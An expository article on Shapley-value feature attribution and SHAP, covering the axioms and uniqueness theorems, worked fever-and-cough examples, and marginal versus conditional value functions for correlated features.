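# Shapley-value feature attribution and SHAP

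## What SHAP computes, with a two-feature example

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining the individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A hospital's model might take a patient's age, temperature and blood pressure and return a risk score of 80. SHAP splits that score into the average score plus one number per input, positive for inputs that raised the score and negative for inputs that lowered it. Lundberg and Lee named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for splitting in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

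The usual setting is tabular data. Each row is one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. A trained model $f$ turns a row $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to that prediction.

In some models, each feature's contribution can be read directly from the formula. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_M x_M$, feature $i$ contributes $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that this term measures the feature against a value of zero, and that one could instead measure it against the average, which gives $\beta_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, also becomes a sum when one takes logarithms. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications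 using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) apply such a model to a passenger on the *Titanic*. The prior chance of survival was 32% and the model predicted 67%. Being female raised the prediction most, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

Decision trees and neural networks do not split into one term per feature. Hiding one feature at a time and measuring the change in output can miss features that matter, even in very small cases. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer at 1, so both inputs appear irrelevant, although they alone produced the answer. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick found the same problem in census data. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, replacing any single feature with a random value did not change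 an income classifier's output. Measuring a feature's effect therefore requires hiding features in groups as well as singly, then combining the resulting differences fairly.

### The Shapley value

SHAP uses cooperative game theory, with the model's features as the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features treated as known, with the rest treated as absent. A value function $v$ assigns each coalition a number, usually the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. With this choice, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction and $v(N)$ is the prediction being explained. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

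This change depends on who is already there. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, handled the dependence by putting the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and taking each player's expected contribution on arrival. Written out for features, with $P_i(\pi)$ for the features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big) \Big]$$

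Many orders put the same features ahead of $i$ and so repeat the same difference. Collecting them gives the subset form, which most papers on SHAP print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!} \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big]$$

The fraction is the share of feature orders in which the features in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $M!$ orders. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two one-feature coalitions 1/6, and the coalition of both other features 1/3. Datta and colleagues suggest remembering this as picking a coalition size at random, then a random coalition of that size. Every size therefore has the same total weight, however many coalitions it includes.

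In any one order, the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ because each is the change in $v$ when a feature joins those before it. Their averages over all orders therefore have the same total. This property is called efficiency, and it is one of a few axioms that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. Exact computation quickly becomes impractical as features are added, because $M$ features form $2^M$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Most practical work therefore relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

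### The fever-and-cough tree

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. A decision tree predicts a patient's risk from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. It predicts 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common. The patient in the example has both, so the prediction is 80.

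There are four coalitions to value. If neither symptom is known, the expected risk is the average over all four combinations, $(80+0+0+0)/4 = 20$. If one knows only that the patient has a fever, cough is a coin toss between 80 and 0, so the expected risk is 40. Knowing only about the cough also gives 40. Knowing both gives 80. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Fever adds | Cough adds |
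|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

Each symptom has a SHAP value of 30, in the same units as the model's output. The base value, 20, is the average risk before anything is known about the patient. This patient's risk is 60 points above that average, and the SHAP values divide those points equally between the two symptoms, so 20 + 30 + 30 = 80.

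The 30 for fever is its share of a joint result, not the amount by which the risk would fall if the fever went away. A patient with a cough and no fever has a predicted risk of 0, so the fall would be 80. Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the Shapley value in a way that shows how the result is shared. Knowing either symptom alone raises the expected risk by 20, which accounts for 40 of the 60 points. The other 20 appear only when both are known. The Shapley value splits this interaction equally, so each symptom receives 20 + 10 = 30. In "1 OR 1" the interaction is negative. With both inputs hidden, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. Knowing either input raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and knowing both also adds only 1/4, so the two separate gains overlap by 1/4. Subtracting half of the overlap from each leaves 1/8 apiece, and 3/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

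The same tree gives a different attribution for a patient with a fever and no cough, whose predicted risk is 0. Learning about the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, but learning about it after the missing cough changes nothing, so fever averages +10. The missing cough lowers the risk by 20 if it comes first and by 40 if it comes second, an average of −30. Adding both values to the starting expected risk of 20 gives the prediction, 20 + 10 − 30 = 0. Fever has a positive value even though the predicted risk is 0, and the value largest in magnitude belongs to cough, a symptom the patient does not have.

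The equal split for the first patient also appeals to some people without training. Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, and asked them to divide the 60 points as they thought best. The most common answer was 30/30. Smaller groups favoured fever, which the tree checks first, or cough, which it checks second. This is about the easiest case to judge, since the two symptoms have identical roles in the model.

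### What it means for a feature to be absent

Trained models generally need a value in every column, so we can't just leave "cough" out. For this reason, Chen and colleagues stress that a model is not a game until someone has chosen a value function. Three choices are common. In each formula, $x_S$ stands for the known values of the case being explained, and $\bar S$ for the absent features.

The baseline value function fills absent features from a single reference input $b$:

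$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

The marginal value function draws them from background data, a set of reference rows, and averages the predictions, ignoring any dependence between the absent features and the known ones. Many papers call it "interventional":

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional value function also averages, but over the values that absent features tend to take in cases that share the known ones. Its other names are "observational" and "on-manifold":

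$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The last two agree on the fever-and-cough tree, because there a fever carries no information about a cough. When features are correlated they can differ a good deal. The baseline version depends heavily on the reference input, as one can check by explaining the patient with both symptoms against each of the four possible patients in turn:

| Reference patient | Base value | Fever | Cough |
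|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Every row adds up to 80, but the four rows divide it differently between the two features. When the reference patient already has a fever, cough gets all 80 and fever gets 0. The bottom row matches the earlier answer because, as Chen and colleagues note, marginal Shapley values are the average of baseline Shapley values over references drawn from the data.

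A row of zeros is a popular baseline, but it can mislead because the attributions may depend on how a feature is coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that includes gender as a feature, applied to a male subject. If male is coded as 0, gender receives an attribution of 0. If male is coded as 1 instead, and the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same, gender receives −10.

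### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley himself applied the value to economics. One example in his 1967 paper divides a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the field. Statisticians came to the same formula through regression, where correlated predictors make it hard to tell which of them matters. Lipovetsky and Conklin applied the Shapley value to that problem in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001). In a 2007 review, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping traces the calculation to an earlier proposal by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold in 1980, and credits Stufken with spotting the link to Shapley in 1992. These methods divide $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains across a whole dataset, so they can rank predictors but can't explain a single patient's score.

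Štrumbelj and Kononenko moved to explaining single predictions. In 2009, they treated a feature as absent by retraining the model without it, which required a new model for every coalition. In 2010, they kept one model and averaged its output over all possible values of the absent features, weighting each value equally. They also sampled feature orders instead of working through them all. In 2014, they drew the replacement values from the training data. Datta and colleagues reached a nearly identical calculation while studying how to audit automated decisions. In their example, a moving company's hiring system receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. Drawing one input at random while leaving the other alone breaks the correlation between them, so an auditor can tell which one the system uses.

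Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to put these methods and several others under one description. (An earlier version of the idea, which extends Štrumbelj's method, is *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, from November 2016.) They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, a sum over switches $z'_i$ that are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent:

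$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

For the patient with both symptoms, $g = 20 + 30 z'_{\text{fever}} + 30 z'_{\text{cough}}$. With both switches on, $g$ returns the prediction, 80, and with both off, it returns the average, 20. With only one on, $g$ only approximates the value function. For fever alone, it gives 50, while the value function gives 40. No sum of separate effects could match the value function in all four cases, because the tree contains an interaction.

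Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this additive form. The methods differ mainly in how they find the $\phi_i$ and what they substitute for an absent feature.

| Method | What replaces an absent feature |
|---|---|
| LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction | Depends on the data: a word count of zero for text, the average of neighbouring pixels for images |
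| DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network | A reference value that the user picks |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, also for neural networks | Zero |
| Shapley regression values | Nothing: one retrains the model without the feature |
| Shapley sampling values (Štrumbelj and Kononenko) | Values sampled from the training data |
| Quantitative Input Influence (Datta and colleagues) | Random values drawn from the data |

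They then proved that, for any fixed way of handling absent features, only one member of this class meets three conditions they considered desirable, and that its attributions are the Shapley values.

### Three things with one name

The Shapley value is a mathematical concept that applies to any game with a finite set of players, such as voters, peasants or columns in a spreadsheet. It involves no model or data.

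Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the game with the conditional value function. Because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, they used approximations to compute them. If we assume that the features are independent, the conditional value function becomes the marginal one. If we also assume that the model is linear, we can replace each absent feature by its average, which amounts to using a single baseline. All three value functions therefore appear within a few lines of the original paper, the second and third as approximations to the first, and later authors have used "SHAP values" for each of them. For a linear model with independent features, all three give the same SHAP value, $\beta_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

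The third is `shap`, the open-source Python library that Lundberg and Lee released with their paper and that Chen and colleagues call the most famous package for the purpose. It includes some algorithms that work for any model and others that work only for trees or neural networks. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for training tree ensembles, also include the tree algorithm. The algorithms do not all fill in absent features the same way, so two analysts can correctly compute SHAP values for the same model and the same patient and get different numbers.

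## The Shapley axioms and what the uniqueness theorem proves

Once a value function is chosen, there are still different ways to divide the prediction. Shapley averaged over orders of arrival, but one could also split the total equally or give all of it to the most influential feature. The usual argument for Shapley's rule is the theorem that, of all the rules that take a game $v$ and return a number $\phi_i(v)$ for each player, only his satisfies four conditions, or axioms, in every game.

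### The four axioms

| Axiom | Formal statement | Meaning for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ | The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction |
| Symmetry | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ | Two features that are interchangeable in every coalition get the same number |
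| Null player | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$ | A feature that never changes the expected output gets zero |
| Additivity | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ | If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs |

Additivity makes it possible to compute SHAP values for a tree ensemble one tree at a time and add them, because the ensemble's output is a sum over its trees. Shapley's original list had only three axioms because one of them covered both efficiency and null players, as the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry on the Shapley value shows.

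### Why only one rule satisfies them

The proof breaks a game into pieces that the axioms can divide in only one way. For any non-empty set of features $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ gives a coalition the value 1 if it includes all of $T$, and 0 otherwise. Every game is a constant plus a weighted sum of unanimity games:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq N} c_T \, u_T(S)$$

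The weights are calculated from the smallest coalitions up. For a single feature, $c_T$ is the gain from knowing that feature alone. For a pair, it is what the pair adds beyond the two single gains. In general, it is the gain from knowing all of $T$ minus the weights of all the smaller sets inside it. In the fever-and-cough tree, fever, cough and the pair each have weight 20.

Now consider one piece, $c_T u_T$. A feature outside $T$ never changes its value, so the null-player axiom gives that feature zero. The features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts add up to $c_T$, which means that each feature in $T$ gets $c_T/|T|$. The constant $v(\varnothing)$ contributes nothing, since every feature is a null player in a constant game. Additivity then puts the pieces back together:

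$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

For fever, this is again 20 + 10 = 30.

This proves that at most one rule satisfies the axioms. The Shapley value satisfies them because its contributions add up to the right total in every order, interchangeable features swap places across the orders, a null player's differences are all zero, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The formula also extends the equal split of the fever-and-cough interaction to any number of features. Each feature gets all of its separate effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

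*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value even if they hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game being explained. A subgame keeps some of the players and leaves out the rest. This result addresses the possible objection that the uniqueness proof applies the axioms to unanimity games nobody wanted to explain.

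### Young's theorem and Lundberg and Lee's version

In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, Young (1985) replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if player $i$'s marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game $v$ as in game $w$, then $\phi_i(v)$ is at least as large as $\phi_i(w)$. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

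Applied in both directions, strong monotonicity means that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same value in both. Young (1982) had noted in a working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, that the proof needs only this weaker condition alongside symmetry and efficiency. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game also has marginal contributions of zero, so that player gets zero too. The rest of the proof writes the game as a weighted sum of unanimity games and uses induction on the number of terms. Deleting a term that does not involve a player leaves that player's marginal contributions unchanged, so the player gets the same value as in a game with fewer terms, where the rule already matches the Shapley value. Players who belong to every term are interchangeable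 and split the remainder equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

Additivity therefore follows from the other conditions. Kumar and colleagues object to additivity for machine-learning models, but anyone who accepts efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity gets the same formula without assuming additivity.

Lundberg and Lee based their uniqueness theorem for SHAP on Young's. Their conditions correspond to Young's as follows:

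| Lundberg and Lee | Young |
|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Efficiency |
| Consistency | Strong monotonicity |
| Missingness: a feature already missing from the input gets zero | No counterpart |
| Left out as redundant | Symmetry |

Missingness differs from the null-player axiom, though the two are easily confused. Missingness covers a feature with no recorded value, such as a temperature that nobody took, whereas a null player is a feature that is present but has no effect. Missingness therefore doesn't apply when every column has a value.

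Lundberg and Lee mistakenly argued that symmetry follows from consistency. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample, a method that adds the features in the same order for every model and gives each feature its marginal contribution in that order. If fever always comes first, the patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough, which add up to 60. The method is also consistent, because each feature's attribution is one of its own marginal contributions and cannot fall if all of those stay the same or rise. But it violates symmetry, since the two symptoms have identical roles in the tree and get different attributions.

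The error does not affect SHAP values, which satisfy symmetry. Van Batenburg (2025) proves a corrected theorem that restores the symmetry condition in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still give the original version, with only the three conditions, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

### A second tree, with more weight on cough

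To show what consistency is good for, Lundberg and colleagues compare the original tree, Model A, with a Model B that adds 10 to the risk whenever the patient has a cough. A patient with both symptoms now has a risk of 90, and a patient with only a cough has a risk of 10. The expected risks for the patient with both symptoms are:

| What is known | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 20 | 25 |
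| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both symptoms | 80 | 90 |

In Model B, cough adds 25 if it arrives first and 45 if it arrives second, an average of 35. Fever still adds 20 or 40, so its average stays at 30. Cough's attribution rises by 5 rather than 10 because half of all patients have a cough, so the average risk also rises by 5.

The Saabas method, an older method for trees, follows the patient's path down from the root. At each split, it credits the change in expected risk to the feature used for that split. Model A splits on fever first, and Model B splits on cough first.

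| Method | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Under the Saabas method, cough's attribution falls from 40 to 25 when the model depends on it more. Fever's attribution doubles, although none of its marginal contributions has changed. An analyst comparing the two versions would conclude that cough had become less important.

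Lundberg and colleagues attribute this to the method's use of a single order, but more precisely, the problem is that the order changes with the tree. A rule that always took fever first would raise cough from 40 to 45, which is consistent. But a rule that always took cough first would give cough 25 and fever 40 in Model B, the same as the Saabas figures, and would still satisfy all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. Consistency only compares one feature across two models, so comparing two features within one model also requires symmetry. Cough adds more than fever in Model B whether it comes first (25 against 20) or second (45 against 40), and the Shapley value always ranks such a feature at least as high as the other.

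### One answer for each value function

The theorem applies to a given game, so the Shapley value is unique only once the value function is fixed. For example, each of the four reference patients led to a different division of the same prediction, and each division was the unique Shapley value of its game. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that citing the theorem cannot justify choosing one version of SHAP over another.

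An axiom can hold for the game without holding for the model. Take the model $f(x, y) = y^2$, which does not use $x$. Nearly all the data consist of the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, with a very rare row (5, 5). The prediction for the rare row is 25, and the average prediction is about 2.5. Under the conditional value function, knowing that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5, so whichever feature is added first accounts for the whole difference of 22.5, and each feature gets 11.25. This does not violate the null-player axiom, because $x$ does change the expected output, but an auditor could easily take the 11.25 as evidence that the model uses $x$. The marginal value function gives $x$ an attribution of zero.

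The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, seven of which did not affect its output. Conditional SHAP values estimated from the training rows were also non-zero for those seven. They also report that additivity fails, but their example leaves each model's unused feature out of its game. The attributions do add up if both features are players in both games.

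For the baseline value function, there is a uniqueness theorem whose conditions apply directly to the model. It needs two further axioms. The first is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Replacing the second axiom with a proportionality condition makes Integrated Gradients the unique method instead. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value divides the total of 216 into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs.

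### Rules that give up an axiom

The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency. It gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{M-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

With two features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree. But suppose the expected risk rises by 60 points only when three symptoms are all known. The Shapley value gives each symptom 20 points. The Banzhaf value gives each 15, because adding a symptom raises the expected risk for only one of the four coalitions of the other two. The three Banzhaf values therefore add up to 45, not 60. If the 60 points depended on ten symptoms together, the Banzhaf value would give each about 0.12, for a total of only 1.2.

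The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom. It also gives a player the same value whenever the player's marginal contributions are the same, as *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) notes, so efficiency is the condition that separates it from the Shapley value. Both belong to a wider family, the probabilistic values, which average marginal contributions using fixed weights. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), all probabilistic values satisfy additivity and the null-player axiom, but they do not in general satisfy efficiency or symmetry.

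In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) keep efficiency and the null-player axiom but give up additivity to save computation. Their rule averages what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. It then spreads any shortfall or excess equally over the features for which at least one of these figures was not zero. Suppose three features produce 24 points only together, and a fourth produces another 24 on its own. The Shapley value gives 8, 8, 8 and 24. ESENSC gives 9, 9, 9 and 21, so the first three features get credit for 3 of the points that the fourth produced on its own. In the paper's tests on housing data, the results were close to exact SHAP values, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of features. ESENSC also has a uniqueness theorem, based on a different list of axioms that includes a limit on how many coalitions the rule may use.

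### From dividing money to explaining predictions

The arguments for the Shapley axioms in dividing money do not carry over to explanations. Business partners need efficiency because all the profit has to go to someone, but an analyst does not have to divide all 60 points of a risk score among single features. Reporting 20 for fever, 20 for cough and 20 for the two together is more informative than reporting 30 for each. In Young's example of allocating costs, monotonicity ensures that a department that reduces its costs does not have to pay more as a result, and symmetry protects partners from unequal treatment. Neither argument applies to features, which do not respond to incentives and have no claim to fair treatment.

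The best reply is that the axioms help the person reading the numbers. Efficiency fixes the total, so 30 means 30 points of risk, and an analyst can check the whole list against the prediction. Banzhaf values have no such fixed total. Consistency lets the analyst compare attributions between versions of a model, and symmetry allows comparisons between features. Sundararajan and Najmi also defend additivity, arguing that an attribution turns the model into a sum and so should preserve any sums the model already contains. These are good reasons to want these properties, but they do not establish that a feature's average contribution over all orders is what a doctor or loan applicant needs to know.

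### Outside information about the order

Aaron Fisher argues in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that symmetry is the axiom whose justification depends most on the setting. A doctor who suspects a broken arm examines it before ordering an X-ray. The examination can greatly change the doctor's estimate of whether the arm is broken, but it would add little after the X-ray. SHAP gives both orders equal weight, so it can understate how much the examination contributes in practice.

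Fisher works through a hypothetical case of COVID-19 screening. A health worker has no cough, a fever and a positive swab. With no information, an analyst puts the probability of infection at 10%. Knowing one fact, the analyst says 5% for no cough, 20% for fever or 96% for the swab. Knowing two, the analyst says 15% without the swab, 93% without the fever and 99% without the cough result. With all three, the answer is 98%. If the swab always comes last, as it usually would in a clinic, fever gets more of the credit (figures in percentage points, rounded):

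| Weights on the orders | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders equal (SHAP) | −3.3 | 7.2 | 84.2 |
| Swab always last | −5 | 10 | 83 |

Both rows satisfy local accuracy and consistency. Fisher proves that any weighted average over the orders satisfies them, provided the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Each order satisfies both conditions by itself, and averaging preserves them. Only symmetry requires the weights to be equal. In a business partnership, the partners can subtract the cost of recruiting each partner from the profit, after which the order of recruitment hardly matters. The cost of a swab, however, is in dollars and cannot be subtracted from a probability, so the order in which people take measurements may contain information that equal weights discard.

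Fisher leaves open whether weighted orders are the only rules that satisfy the two conditions. Khmelnitskaya published a closely related theorem, with the null-player axiom added, in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999), but withdrew it in a 2009 erratum because an example in the paper contradicted it. Other rules exist even with only two features. One gives the first feature the larger of its two marginal contributions and the second feature the smaller of its two. The two attributions always add up to the total, and neither can fall when that feature's marginal contributions rise. For the patient with both symptoms, this rule gives fever 40 and cough 20, as if cough had come first. In "1 OR 1" it gives the first input 1/4 and the second input 0, as if the first input had come first. No fixed weighting of the two orders produces both results.

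Fisher considers equal weights a reasonable default for debugging a model. When we know something about how the features arise or are measured, the weights become another modelling choice alongside the value function. Asymmetric Shapley values use the weights to favour orders in which causes come before their effects.

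## Correlated features: marginal, conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Suppose a model has two features and simply returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. The marginal and conditional value functions disagree about only one of the four coalitions:

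| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With only $x_2$ known, the marginal version draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where it averages 0. The conditional version draws $x_1$ from cases where $x_2$ is 1, where it averages 0.8. Averaging over the two feature orders gives SHAP values of (1, 0) for the marginal version and (0.6, 0.4) for the conditional version.

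The conditional version therefore gives $x_2$ 40% of the credit, although changing $x_2$ never changes the prediction. At (1, −1), the marginal values are still (1, 0), but the conditional values become (1.4, −0.4). A low $x_2$ lowers the expected prediction, so $x_1$ gets extra credit for raising it to the actual value.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that (1, 0) is the right answer. They treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish those inputs from the real-world attributes that the inputs record. Height and weight are related in people, but an analyst can type in a different height and leave the weight alone. Causal inference, the study of what happens when someone changes a variable instead of just observing it, writes such a change with Judea Pearl's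 do-operator. Setting some inputs by hand does not affect the distribution of the others, so

$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why that function is also called "interventional". The analyst draws the absent features together from the same background row, so they keep their correlations with one another and lose only their connection to the known features.

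This argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. It also reverses Lundberg and Lee's account of SHAP. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal approximation correct and the conditional definition mistaken, and they warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

They also ran experiments on linear models, using $\beta_i(x_i - E[x_i])$ as the true attribution. In one, they picked four features at random from smartphone recordings of human activity, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The marginal values came closer to the chosen truth, but that truth is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the test could not have favoured the conditional version. The experiment does show that the two versions can differ noticeably on real data.

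### The cost of unrealistic inputs

To value the coalition that contains only $x_2$, the marginal version pairs $x_2 = 1$ with values of $x_1$ from the whole population, such as −2. When $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations below the mean. This does no harm here because the model is simple, but a neural network or a large tree ensemble may return almost anything for a row unlike its training data.

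*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a starker example. An engineer adds a third feature that is the product of the first two. A value of the third feature drawn from another row will almost always differ from that product, but the model's predictions for these impossible rows still count towards the explanation. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic rows but behave differently on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP produces, so that the explanations look fair.

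The problem also arises without an attacker. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In 99% of the rows, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector identified all of these rows correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. The marginal version failed to do so in a quarter of cases even with very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

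The marginal version failed because combining part of a "0" row with part of a "1" row creates an outlier even if both rows were normal, so the calculation produced the anomalies it was supposed to explain. The conditional version had an advantage it would lack in practice, because the researchers had generated the data and could sample from the true conditional distributions.

### The case for conditional values

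Conditional values depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data, often called the data manifold. If two models agree on all realistic inputs, they get the same conditional attributions, however different their formulas are. To see this, change the correlation in the opening example from 0.8 to 1, so that the two features are always equal. The following three models then make the same prediction for every possible case, but their marginal values at (1, 1) are completely different:

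| Model | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | (10, −9) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Frye and colleagues show why the choice between marginal and conditional values matters for discrimination. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing it whenever switching the person's recorded sex changed the output. The original and adjusted networks agreed on 98.5% of cases and were equally accurate. In the adjusted network, the marginal value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional attributions stayed similar to those of the original.

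They consider the zero misleading because the two networks treat men and women nearly the same way, but it correctly describes the adjusted network, which hardly responds to the sex column. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses that column should look at the marginal value. The conditional value is more useful for learning whether a person's sex is informative about the prediction, including through other columns, but it cannot show which columns the model uses.

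Frye and colleagues also show that, for a model that has learned the true probabilities, the conditional value of a coalition is the probability of the outcome given its features alone. Conditional attributions then describe how informative each feature is about the outcome. They tested this on survey data by predicting whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and divided the accuracies among the features. The results were nearly the same as those from averaging the conditional Shapley values of a single forest.

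### Estimating the conditional distributions

The conditional version requires a separate distribution for each coalition, that of the absent features given the known ones. The most direct approach is to average the model's predictions over training rows that match the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this fails with continuous data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the dataset, any one of them matches only the patient's own row, so all features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

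Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, compare several better estimators. The simplest assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The absent features then have a conditional mean of

$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$$

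In the opening example this is 0 + 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8. A second estimator, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between features. A third doesn't assume a normal distribution at all and gives more weight to training rows that are closer to the case on the known features. This works well when only a few features are known, but close matches become rare as more are added. A combined method therefore uses the weighted rows for up to three known features and the normal distribution for larger coalitions.

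One of their tests used ten features with skewed distributions and an XGBoost model. They measured the average absolute distance from the true conditional Shapley values:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, with marginal filling | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Joint normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Weighted training rows | 0.307 |
| Weighted rows and normal distribution combined | 0.199 |

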